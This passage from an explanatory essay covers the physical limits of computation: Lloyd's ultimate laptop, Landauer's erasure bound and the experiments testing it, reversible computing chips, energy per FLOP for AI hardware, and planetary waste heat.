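Compressing the laptop reduces its memory but not its speed, which depends only on energy. It also shortens the time signals take to travel between parts. In the one-litre version, a bit can change about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts have to operate mostly independently.

The compression ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, over 500 billion times smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculates that it would hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, exactly Bekenstein's limit for that mass and radius. A bit would take 7 × 10^-35 seconds to change. A signal could travel around the horizon in a similar time, so every bit could influence every other within one step. Each bit would account for more than two joules of the hole's energy.

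Lloyd estimates that such a small hole would evaporate in 10^-19 seconds, long enough for about 10^32 operations. It would release the whole kilogram as radiation, with the energy of a 21-megaton bomb. A user would have to write the program into the matter that formed the hole and read the answer from subtle correlations in this radiation. Lloyd's proposal therefore depends on information surviving inside a black hole and coming out again, an idea he took from work in string theory. He warns that the lifetime may be shorter, since a hole this hot would probably emit more kinds of particle than his estimate allows for.

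Gravity may lower these limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit for a one-kilogram computer about a thousand times below Lloyd's if the machine is highly parallel, like the one-litre laptop, and at 10^42 operations per second if it works strictly step by step. For the one-kilogram black hole, it gives about 10^47 operations per second.

### A ceiling without a design

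Lloyd says he has no method of construction, and nobody has proposed a method for several of the steps. Ordinary matter does not turn into light, and its protons and neutrons survive even a nuclear explosion. Lloyd allows them to vanish because a black hole could form inside the computer and evaporate into radiation. Half a kilogram of antimatter, which would first have to be made, could also eliminate them by annihilating with half a kilogram of ordinary matter.

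The radiation would also need a container. Its pressure is a third of its energy per unit volume, or 3 × 10^19 pascals, which is roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. No material can withstand anything close to this, and the mass of any wall would have to count towards the one kilogram.

The computer would also require complete control over the exact state of the plasma, which Lloyd assumes is possible. He notes that designers of quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because control is easier there. Small quantum computers already reach the speed limit, and Lloyd takes this as evidence that the limits are more than theoretical. But they reach it only for the energy that drives their gates, so they don't bring us closer to a computer that uses all of mc².

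Lloyd's example of computing at high energy, a collision between two nuclei, gives experimenters little control over the computation. When nuclei of 100 particles each collide in an accelerator at 200 billion electronvolts per particle, the debris has enough entropy for 10^4 to 10^5 bits. The collision lasts 10^-25 seconds, which leaves time for about 10^4 operations, or roughly one per bit. Experimenters can choose the initial state of the nuclei, but they cannot use the collision to compute anything except its own outcome.

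Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop is best read as an upper limit on speed and memory. It isn't evidence that a machine could reach even a billionth of a billionth of either limit.

### What ordinary matter could store

Solid matter holds less information, but engineers can at least imagine how to use it. Drexler's proposals for molecular memory would use roughly ten atoms per bit. At that density, a kilogram of carbon would store 5 × 10^24 bits. The figure seems reasonable when compared with DNA. Each nucleotide in a single strand has about 33 atoms and is one of four types, so it stores two bits. Living cells therefore already build memory that uses about 16 atoms per bit, or about 33 in the usual double strand. Drexler's figure excludes the machinery that reads and writes the bits, which could easily take up more atoms than the memory does.

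Lloyd sees no physical reason why each atom could not hold its own bit, since small quantum computers already store information in single atoms and nuclei. He estimates the total at around 10^25 bits per kilogram. If the electric forces between electrons and nuclei performed the logic operations, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second, giving a total of 10^40 operations per second. This is about one thirty-fifth of the limit set by the energy of chemical bonds.

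If matter were packed as tightly as in an atomic nucleus and every proton and neutron stored one bit in the direction of its spin, a kilogram would hold 6 × 10^26 bits. That is only twelve times as many as a kilogram of carbon with one bit per atom, but the matter would take up far less space, fitting into a cube less than two thousandths of a millimetre wide. Matter in bulk stays that dense only under the gravity of a neutron star, and a loose kilogram of it would fly apart.

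| One kilogram of | Bits | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte memory cards | about 3 × 10^16 | existing product |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | theory, at Bekenstein's limit |
| Carbon, ten atoms per bit | 5 × 10^24 | estimate, no working device |
| Carbon, one atom per bit | 5 × 10^25 | estimate, shown for a few atoms |
| Nuclear matter, one bit per particle | 6 × 10^26 | arithmetic only |
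| Hot radiation in one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 | theory |
| Anything in a one-litre sphere | 1.6 × 10^42 | Bekenstein bound |

The memory cards hold about as much as the black hole because the bound shrinks with the radius, and the hole is 10^25 times smaller than a card. Storage has come much closer to its limits than speed has. One bit per atom would be about a billion times what the memory cards hold, whereas graphics processors are about twenty orders of magnitude below the chemical limit on speed. Lloyd expected the limits on memory to be easier to approach than those on speed.

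A very dense memory needs processors spread throughout it, each working on the data nearby, because reading everything through one connection would take too long. Lloyd considers a memory of 10^23 bits, which about two grams of carbon could hold at one bit per atom. A single connection carrying 10^12 bits per second would take more than 3,000 years to read it all.

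## The energy cost of erasing a bit

A computer with a fixed amount of memory eventually fills it, and can then store a new result only by overwriting an old one. In 1961 Landauer argued that overwriting releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per erased bit, whatever the memory is made of.

### One molecule in a box

Physicists usually derive the principle from a box with a partition down the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The molecule represents a 0 in the left half and a 1 in the right half. The surroundings keep the box at temperature T. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the molecule in the left half, whichever half it started in.

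Somebody who knows where the molecule is can in principle do this without using energy. If it is on the left, they do nothing. If it is on the right, they slide it across between two pistons, which takes no net work because the volume available to it stays the same. But these are two different procedures, and a machine that erases an unknown bit needs a single procedure that works in both cases.

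It could remove the partition, let the molecule wander through the whole box, and then push a piston in slowly from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of kT/V in a volume V. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box to half of it, gives the work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

The energy of such a gas depends only on its temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. The memory had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings has risen by the same amount.

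Erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of work would break the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose the molecule can move throughout the box. A machine inserts the partition, records which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push a piston outwards until it has the whole box again. The machine gains kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings, and everything is as before except for the one-bit record. If erasing that record took less work than was gained, the machine could repeat the cycle forever, powered only by heat from its surroundings.

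At 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum falls to 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. This reduces total energy use only if the surroundings are also cold. In a room at 300 kelvin, keeping the computer at 3 kelvin takes work, and even an ideal refrigerator would release a hundred times as much heat into the room as it removed from the computer, which cancels the saving.

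### Which operations lose information

An operation loses information when its output does not determine its input. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give AND, NAND, OR, XOR and resetting a bit to zero as examples. A NOT gate loses no information because its output determines its input.

The amount of information lost depends on the gate. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so each output leaves two possible input pairs and the gate loses one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 leaves three possible pairs, and if all four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits on average. A machine has to dissipate energy for this loss only if it discards the inputs, and reversible computers try to avoid that by never discarding them.

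Erasing lopsided data takes less energy than erasing evenly mixed data. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, shows this with the same box. Before removing the partition, the machine slides it slowly until the left part takes up a fraction p of the volume. If the molecule is on the left, it does work as its space expands, and the whole erasure takes only −kT ln p of work. If it is on the right, the machine compresses it, and the erasure takes −kT ln(1 − p). With p at 0.99, erasing a 0 takes 0.01 kT and erasing a 1 takes 4.6 kT. For a memory in which 99 per cent of the bits are 0, the average is 0.056 kT, less than a tenth of kT ln 2. With the same p, the average for an even mixture would be 2.3 kT, over three times the minimum.

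### Measuring the heat

Bérut and his colleagues first published a test of the principle in 2012. As the memory, they used a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser beam switched between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating two wells in which the bead could rest. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to jump across by chance.

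To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead towards one well. They then stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting, starting equally often from each well. They used the bead's path and the force of the water to calculate the heat.

The heat fell as the push became longer. Bérut and colleagues fitted the results with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the length of the push in seconds. The constant came to 0.72 kT, while the principle predicts kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. The error on each measurement was 0.15 kT, so the agreement is good but the test is not precise. They also did not measure the heat from moving the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the minimum. The principle limits only the average heat, and in some runs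 the bead released less than kT ln 2, or even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water pushed it the right way.

Another group replaced the two laser spots with a feedback trap, in which instruments track a particle and electric forces push it as though it sat in a pair of wells. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) reports that halving the number of possible states took at least kT ln 2 of work. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a later version with unequal wells, in which erasure could take less than that. This is consistent with the principle, because a particle that finishes in the larger well gains entropy, so the surroundings have to absorb less. The reduction disappears if the memory has to return to its starting condition.

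Magnets resemble commercial memory more closely. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) used a large array of identical magnets, each small enough to be magnetized in a single direction. Each magnet tends to point one way or the other along a line called its easy axis, and the direction stores the bit. The experimenters applied one field across this axis to remove that tendency and another along it to set the new value, changing both over many seconds. They measured the magnetization with reflected light and plotted it against each field. The plots form loops, and the difference between their areas gives the energy lost.

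Gaudenzi (2017), in *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage*, accepts that the bead and magnet experiments both reached the limit, but notes that they did so by working slowly. Gaudenzi's memory device was a crystal of molecules that each contain eight iron atoms and act as a tiny magnet. Raising a magnetic field from 0 to 2 tesla lets each molecule switch between its two magnetic directions, which corresponds to removing the partition from the box. Three further steps store the new value.

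There is also evidence that the energy dissipation comes from losing information rather than from handling it. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge moved gradually through a resistor. When the transfer erased no information, it dissipated much less energy than kT ln 2.

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a more general relation without erasing a bit. They started with two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, 49 micrometres long, between which atoms could tunnel. Over about two milliseconds they raised a barrier that stopped the tunnelling and drove the clouds out of equilibrium. They then released the clouds, photographed how they interfered, and repeated this for delays of up to 65 milliseconds. From the images they reconstructed the quantum state,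 treating one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment.

In its general form, the principle equates two sums. The first adds the system's change in entropy to the energy it passes to its environment, with the energy divided by kT. The second adds the growth in correlations between the system and its environment to the change in how far the environment is from equilibrium. Aimet and colleagues found that both sums agreed with theory. Very little energy passed to the environment, and the entropy change dominated the first sum. The experiment therefore supports this equality in a complicated quantum system, but the best evidence for kT ln 2 as a minimum still comes from the experiments with beads and magnets.

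### Erasing quickly and reliably

The bead experiment shows why faster erasure takes more energy. Water resists a moving bead in proportion to its speed, so crossing the same distance in half the time doubles the heat from friction. Dragging this bead one micrometre in one second takes about 2 × 10^-20 joules, or 4.5 kT. That is comparable to the energy above the minimum that Bérut and colleagues measured, 8.15 kT divided by τ, with τ in seconds. A ten-second push therefore takes about 1.5 kT in total. If the formula still holds at one second, the total rises to almost 9 kT, thirteen times the minimum. Smaller parts with less friction can move faster for the same energy, but any given device approaches the minimum only as it moves infinitely slowly.

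A machine can go below kT ln 2 if it is willing to make mistakes. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum becomes

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The minimum heat released by an erasure that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is 0.19 kT. The bead released 0.26 kT in a 40-second run with that success rate. At 50 per cent success the minimum is zero, because the bit is still as random as it was before.

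High reliability also requires a high barrier, or the bit may flip before the erasure is complete. Bérut and colleagues achieved at most about 95 per cent success over the whole procedure. Simulations of the procedure gave 94 per cent with a barrier of 8 kT and 99 per cent with 15 kT. A barrier of 15 kT need not produce 15 kT of heat, because a machine can in principle recover the energy it uses to raise the barrier, although ordinary chips do not.

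### Norton's objection

In *Waiting for Landauer*, the philosopher John Norton (2011) accepts that erasing a bit by removing the partition releases kT ln 2, but denies that this proves anything about erasure in general. He argues that the derivation shows only that this particular procedure is wasteful, and that the waste comes from removing the partition.

Norton disputes another common proof, in which erasure halves the range of states open to the molecule, so the surroundings must gain the entropy that the memory loses. He argues that the molecule was only ever in one half of the box, so erasure has to move it but need not reduce the range of states open to it. He also rejects proofs that treat a memory full of random data as though its molecules were wandering freely. The probability of one half that a stored bit is 1 describes our ignorance, since the molecule stays in its half of the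 box.

James Ladyman and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in 2007 with an argument from the second law, similar to the one about a machine that runs on warm air. Norton answered that the idealized steps in their proof, such as finding the molecule without losing any heat, would already let a machine break the second law. He also described how such steps could erase a bit without dissipating heat. One removes the partition, puts it back, checks where the molecule is, and repeats until the molecule is on the left.

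Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, maintained that the proof holds. *Going Round in Circles* explains that something has to check the molecule and decide whether to try again, and that this controller needs its own memory. Either the machine must later reset this memory, which takes energy, or a record of the bit survives and the machine has not erased the information. I find nothing in Norton's scheme that accounts for the energy this reset takes, and the reply seems right for any machine that has to work unattended.

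Myrvold's proof meets the complaint that the derivation covers only one procedure. He assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, with no correlation to the memory, and that the machine applies the same programme of forces whatever the bit is. If erasing a 0 then costs D₀ on average and erasing a 1 costs D₁,

e^(−D₀/kT) + e^(−D₁/kT) ≤ 1.

When erasing either value of the bit takes the same energy, that energy must be at least kT ln 2. The sliding partition reaches this limit exactly for every p, so no other procedure can use less energy for both values.

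The bead data provide a check on this inequality. If an erasure is run backwards from 0, the bead ends in one of the two wells, so the probabilities of ending in each well add up to one. By a theorem of statistical physics, each probability equals the average of e^(−W/kT) over the forward runs that began in that well, where W is the work done on the bead. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, which gives Myrvold's inequality. In the experiment, the two averages always added up to roughly one. In a simulated five-second push they were 0.86 and 0.17, and in a thirty-second push 0.59 and 0.45.

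Norton (2026) maintains in *Too Good to Be True* that nobody has proposed a way to erase lopsided data, in which one bit value is more likely than the other, for less than k ln 2 of entropy per bit. Myrvold's sliding partition appears to be such a proposal. Norton could answer with his more serious objection, that nobody can slide a partition so gently against a single molecule.

At the molecular scale, random motion can undo any step as easily as complete it. Norton argues that a step goes forward reliably only if it creates entropy, and that the odds of it completing rather than reversing are e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy created. Odds of 20 to 1 require every step to create 3k of entropy, over four times Landauer's minimum, whether or not it erases anything. *Going Round in Circles* disputes the premise that processes advance only through spontaneous fluctuations.

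Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton's “…Shook…” and Myrvold's “Shakin' …”*, later agreed that their results are compatible. Norton counts the entropy created by the machinery that drives a step, whereas Myrvold leaves it out, both here and in the fuller proof of *Shakin' All Over* (2020). The heat reported for the bead experiment also excludes it. The laser beam carried at least 15 milliwatts, or 0.15 joules over a ten-second push, which is more than 10^19 times the heat that the researchers attributed to the bead. Most of that light served no purpose in the erasure, but a complete computer has to power and cool its own controls.

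The dispute matters less for estimating a computer's heat than its tone suggests. Norton's criticism of the proofs has not produced a way to erase unknown bits with less energy than those proofs allow, and his argument about fluctuations implies that real machines need more.

### From erased bits to FLOPs

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin graphics processors. The site performs 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers at full speed, using 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, it uses 6.3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. The energy per useful FLOP is higher whenever processors wait for data.

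Comparing these figures with Landauer's minimum requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates ten for an 8-bit FLOP. The operation loses eight bits because it takes in two numbers and outputs one, and the other two allow for intermediate steps. Erasing ten bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 2.9 × 10^-20 joules, which permits about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought assumes that current hardware achieves 10^13 FLOP per joule, and so estimates that efficiency could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude before reaching this limit.

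The estimate of current hardware holds up, since NVIDIA's site would achieve 7 × 10^12. The figure of ten erasures is harder to defend. A number in a common 8-bit format has four significant binary digits, so a textbook multiplication needs 16 one-bit products. Adding these products and combining the exponents brings the total to around 100 gates, and in an ordinary chip each gate erases its previous output by overwriting it. The same count gives about 700 gates for 16-bit numbers, which have 11 significant binary digits. A machine that erased only ten bits would have to undo most of its intermediate steps, which is a form of reversible computing.

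Counting only inputs and outputs can also give far fewer than ten bits erased per FLOP. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes two billion FLOPs, because the machine uses each number a thousand times, but it takes in only two million numbers and puts out one million. Even if it then discards all the inputs, the difference is one million numbers, which at eight bits each is eight million bits, or 0.004 bits per FLOP. Ten is therefore a convention between what ordinary gates erase and what the calculation requires.

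Forethought also assumes that each erasure uses only the minimum energy, with nothing extra for speed or reliability. If Norton is right and each gate must succeed with odds of 10^20 to 1, each step would have to create 46k of entropy, or 1.9 × 10^-19 joules of heat at 300 kelvin. Even with those odds, a single Rubin processor using 100 gates per FLOP would have a failed step about once a minute.

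| Assumptions | Minimum energy per FLOP | Remaining improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 10 erasures | 2.9 × 10^-20 J | 5,000,000 times |
| 8-bit, 100 erasures | 2.9 × 10^-19 J | 500,000 times |
| 16-bit, 700 erasures | 2.0 × 10^-18 J | 300,000 times |
| 8-bit, 100 steps at 46 kT each | 1.9 × 10^-17 J | 7,500 times |

Six orders of magnitude is therefore near the optimistic end for a machine built from ordinary gates, and four is a reasonable guess if its parts must be fast and reliable.

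According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. At that pace, they would close the 7,500-fold gap in about 27 years and the five-million-fold gap in about 46. *Bit operations*, a blog post, extrapolates from a thousandfold improvement in supercomputers over twenty years and estimates that computers will reach Landauer's limit in about fifty years. These trends may not continue. Forethought cites an estimate that current chip technology can improve only 200-fold, which would take about sixteen years at the present rate. Further gains would need a different kind of hardware.

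## Computing without erasing: reversible machines

Landauer's minimum applies to each bit a machine erases, so a machine that erased fewer bits could compute more for the same heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed that no computation has to erase its intermediate results. His reversible machine computes forwards and keeps everything an ordinary computer would overwrite. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate bits to their starting values.

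### Compute, copy, run backwards

The Toffoli gate is a simple example of a reversible logic gate. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so the gate loses no information.

Suppose a machine has to find whether x, y and z are all 1. It uses two scratch bits, t and w, and a blank bit for the answer. If all three inputs are 1, the bits change like this:

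| Step | t | w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip t if x and y are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip w if t and z are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip the answer if w is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip w if t and z are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip t if x and y are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same steps work for every input. The last two steps clear the scratch bits without erasing them in Landauer's sense, because x, y and z still determine the values of t and w. The machine ends with its inputs, the answer and clean scratch memory. It must erase bits only if it later discards the inputs or the answer.

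For a program of T steps, this method takes slightly more than 2T steps, but it may need room for T intermediate records. Bennett published a method in 1989 that needs far less memory. It divides the program into segments and saves the machine's full state only at the end of each. To clear a saved state, the machine goes back to the previous one and runs the segment between them in reverse. A group of k segments takes k forward runs to reach the end and k − 1 reverse runs to clear the states in between, for a total of 2k − 1. The machine can treat the group as one long segment and combine groups in the same way. With n levels of grouping, it covers k^n segments in (2k − 1)^n runs and never holds more than n(k − 1) + 1 saved states besides the starting one.

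For a program of about a million segments, this gives:

| Levels of grouping | Segments per group | Runs | Saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 million | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4 million | 1,999 |
| 6 | 10 | 47 million | 55 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.5 billion | 21 |

Each run also has to clear its own intermediate records, which roughly doubles the time. Sandberg describes the overhead as slight and says a program needing time T and memory S can run reversibly in time proportional to T and memory proportional to S × T^a, with a as small as one likes. But in the table, a is one divided by the number of levels, and each added level can nearly double the time. Reducing a to a very small value can therefore add many steps, and every step of a real machine releases some heat.

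### Moving charge slowly

An electronic chip stores a bit as charge on a wire, which behaves like a small capacitor. If a switch suddenly connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored on the wire and half turns into heat in the switch, however low the switch's resistance. When the wire later discharges to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

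A reversible chip instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage is never far behind. If the ramp lasts a time t, the current is CV/t. In a circuit of resistance R, it produces

I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV²

of heat. This holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the wire naturally takes to charge. A ramp of 100 RC releases one-fiftieth of the heat of a sudden switch, and doubling the length of the ramp halves the heat again. Lowering the supply just as gradually draws the charge back out, and a resonator, an electrical version of a pendulum, can store the returned energy for the next cycle.

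*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives CV² for a modern high-performance gate as 6.5 × 10^-16 joules. This is about 230,000 times Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin. A ramp would have to last about 230,000 RC to reduce its heat to that minimum. If RC is a picosecond, that is 0.23 microseconds, or about 700 clock cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor.

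Slow ramps save energy only if the logic is also reversible. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, explains that charge can return to the supply only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit un-computes the bit. If the circuit has no record of whether a wire is high or low, it cannot match the supply to the wire's voltage, and connecting the two at different voltages wastes the stored energy. Erasing a bit in these chips can therefore dissipate around ½CV², over 100,000 times Landauer's minimum.

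Norton argues that molecular steps go forward reliably only if they create entropy. This does not rule out a large saving, because a machine can finish long programs dependably without each step being reliable. Suppose a machine creates only 0.01k of entropy per step, which gives odds of 1.01 to 1 that it moves forward. It wanders back and forth, gaining about one step for every 200 it takes. When its expected advance reaches a million steps, its actual advance is typically within about 14,000 steps of that figure. Creating less entropy again makes the machine slower, since halving the entropy per step halves the rate of progress.

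### More devices at lower speed

An ideal reversible device run at half speed releases half as much heat per operation. It also performs half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. Four such devices together use as much power as one at full speed and perform twice as many operations per second. In an ordinary chip at a fixed voltage, slowing the clock does not reduce the switching energy per operation.

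| Speed of each device | Heat per operation | Devices at the same total power | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 1/100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The total output of N devices sharing power P grows as the square root of N × P. At fixed power, a hundredfold gain therefore takes ten thousand times as much hardware. A single chain of steps then runs a hundred times more slowly, so the extra hardware helps only with work that can be divided among the devices.

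### What still produces heat

Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak. A transistor lets a small current through even when it is switched off, so the longer an operation lasts, the more energy it loses this way. Suppose an operation loses 100 units of energy to resistance and 1 to leakage. At a tenth of the speed, it loses 10 to each, for a total of 20. At a hundredth of the speed, it loses 1 to resistance and 100 to leakage, for a total of 101, the same as at full speed. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal, so slowing this operation down can reduce its energy loss by a factor of about five at most.

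Correcting errors also takes energy, since several faulty states have to become a single correct one. Sandberg gives the probability that thermal noise pushes a stored bit over an energy barrier of height E as proportional to e^(−E/kT). The heat from correcting n bits is then proportional to

n × kT ln 2 × e^(−E/kT).

If noise pushes a bit at 300 kelvin against its energy barrier 10^13 times per second, about the rate at which atoms in a solid vibrate, a bit with a barrier of 10^-19 joules flips about 330 times a second. With a barrier of 2 × 10^-19 joules it flips once every three years, and with 3 × 10^-19 joules, once every 90 billion years. A higher barrier does not necessarily mean more heat, as with the bead in water.

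Even with the middle barrier, a memory of 10^24 bits would suffer 10^16 thermal errors a second, but correcting them at Landauer's minimum would release only 0.03 milliwatts. Other faults, such as those from cosmic rays and software bugs, do not become rarer in the same way. In Sandberg's example, each bit suffers one such error every million seconds, and correcting these would add 3 milliwatts. If each correction instead used ½CV² of energy, as in a modern gate, correcting the same errors would release over 300 watts. A reliable memory can therefore release very little heat, but only if the machine erases bits efficiently.

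A reversible machine can clear a bit that it computed by running the computation backwards, but it cannot do this with data from outside, such as a camera image or a message, because it does not contain whatever produced that data. It must store such data forever or erase it. Erasing 10^12 bits a second at 300 kelvin takes at least 3 nanowatts, so this would matter mainly to a machine that took in enormous amounts of data. Sandberg also counts the energy needed for physical work such as repairs, and judges the total energy needs of a large reversible computer to be relatively modest.

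The timing signals may be the hardest part of a reversible chip to make efficient. The power supply is also the clock, since its rising and falling voltages drive every step. Ordinary chips distribute the clock signal through amplifiers, but in a reversible chip these would waste the energy the design is meant to save. A network without amplifiers avoids this loss, but the signals weaken and lose their shape over long wires.

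The resonator also loses about 2π/Q of its energy in each cycle, where Q is its quality factor. With a Q of 100 it loses 6 per cent, so even with perfect logic the chip could reuse its energy only about sixteen times. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, identifies the quality of the inductor, the coil-like part of the resonator, as the main reason earlier chips did not reach the market.

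### Hardware in 2025 and 2026

According to DeBenedictis, about a dozen research programmes have made test chips that change voltages slowly and recover energy. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. Michael Frank worked on several generations of this hardware, including test systems he built at MIT in the 1990s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that he later left the field for a time. He returned to lead a research group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Sandia credits its team with a test chip and a family of logic circuits that in principle change voltage without sudden jumps.

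Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* attributes more detailed figures to Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley. The chip ran at 500 megahertz, and Vaire itself measured recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors. The article is careless in places, and one heading gives 1.77 as "177 Fold". Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor R as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle,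 so the fraction recovered is 1 − 1/R. That gives 29 per cent for the adder, in line with the figure in Science News, and 44 per cent for the capacitors.

Vaire's earlier announcements were more optimistic. In May 2025, *Fortune* reported the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, which nobody had independently verified (Kahn, 2025). BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) attributes a 50 per cent saving to the resonator, only one part of the chip. Simulations had predicted a recovery factor of 2, which also corresponds to 50 per cent, but the measured values were lower. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and that a second chip would focus on the logic. In September 2026, Vaire's list of articles included no results from a second chip, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026)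 said that further demonstrations were still to come.

FirstPrinciples cites a theoretical estimate that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and says Vaire hopes to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028. If the baseline is a modern gate using 0.65 femtojoules, a 4,000-fold improvement would still leave each operation at 57 times Landauer's minimum. A 30 per cent saving would leave it at about 160,000 times. Ice River shows that a chip can recover some of its switching energy, but it operates far from the range where Landauer's principle would limit an ordinary computer.

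DeBenedictis proposes making better inductors from thin superconducting layers, which store energy in the motion of electrons. One existing chip controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin and dissipates at most 165 milliwatts. He calculates that a single layer could supply a reversible version of it, while a leading AI processor would need hundreds of layers. His paper is a feasibility study and does not report a working chip.

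### From a limit on heat to a limit on matter

For an ideal reversible machine, the heat released per operation is roughly

e × kT ln 2 + c × f,

where e is the number of bits erased per operation, f is the speed of each device, and c depends on how the device works. Earley proved in 2022 that a reversible computer must still emit some heat. This agrees with the formula, in which the second term disappears only when the machine stops. But no known law sets a minimum for either term at low speed, so a designer can keep reducing the heat by erasing less and running more slowly.

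An ordinary computer that erases one bit per operation cannot perform more operations per second than its power divided by kT ln 2. A reversible computer that erases one bit every thousand operations could perform up to a thousand times as many, if it had enough slow devices to keep the second term small. If such machines work at scale, a planet's computing capacity would depend not only on the Landauer limit but also on how many devices the planet's matter could supply, how much they leaked, and how long their users were willing to wait.

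## Getting rid of heat from a planet

Every machine on a planet heats its surroundings, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts from each square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Doubling the temperature therefore multiplies the radiation by sixteen.

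### Earth's heat balance

Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates about as much. A bare black ball would do this at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages 288 kelvin, at which it emits 390 watts per square metre. Only 238 watts reach space, because water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb infrared light and send part of it back down. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe this balance with one equation:

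S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the incoming sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), A is the fraction reflected (0.3), and Q is the heat that machines add to each square metre. τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. It is the radiation that escapes to space divided by the radiation the surface emits, and is 0.61 today. If τ stays the same as the planet warms, the surface temperature is 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) kelvin.

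| New heat | Multiple of present energy use | Surface, today's greenhouse effect | Surface, no greenhouse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^13 W | 1 | 288 K (+0.01) | 255 K |
| 1.9 × 10^15 W | 100 | 289 K (+1.1) | 256 K |
| 1.9 × 10^16 W | 1,000 | 299 K (+11) | 264 K |
| 1.2 × 10^17 W, equal to absorbed sunlight | 6,300 | 342 K (+54) | 303 K |
| 1.2 × 10^18 W | 63,000 | 524 K | 464 K |
| 1.2 × 10^19 W | 630,000 | 913 K | 807 K |

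Humanity's present energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7. Waste heat is therefore a minor cause of today's warming.

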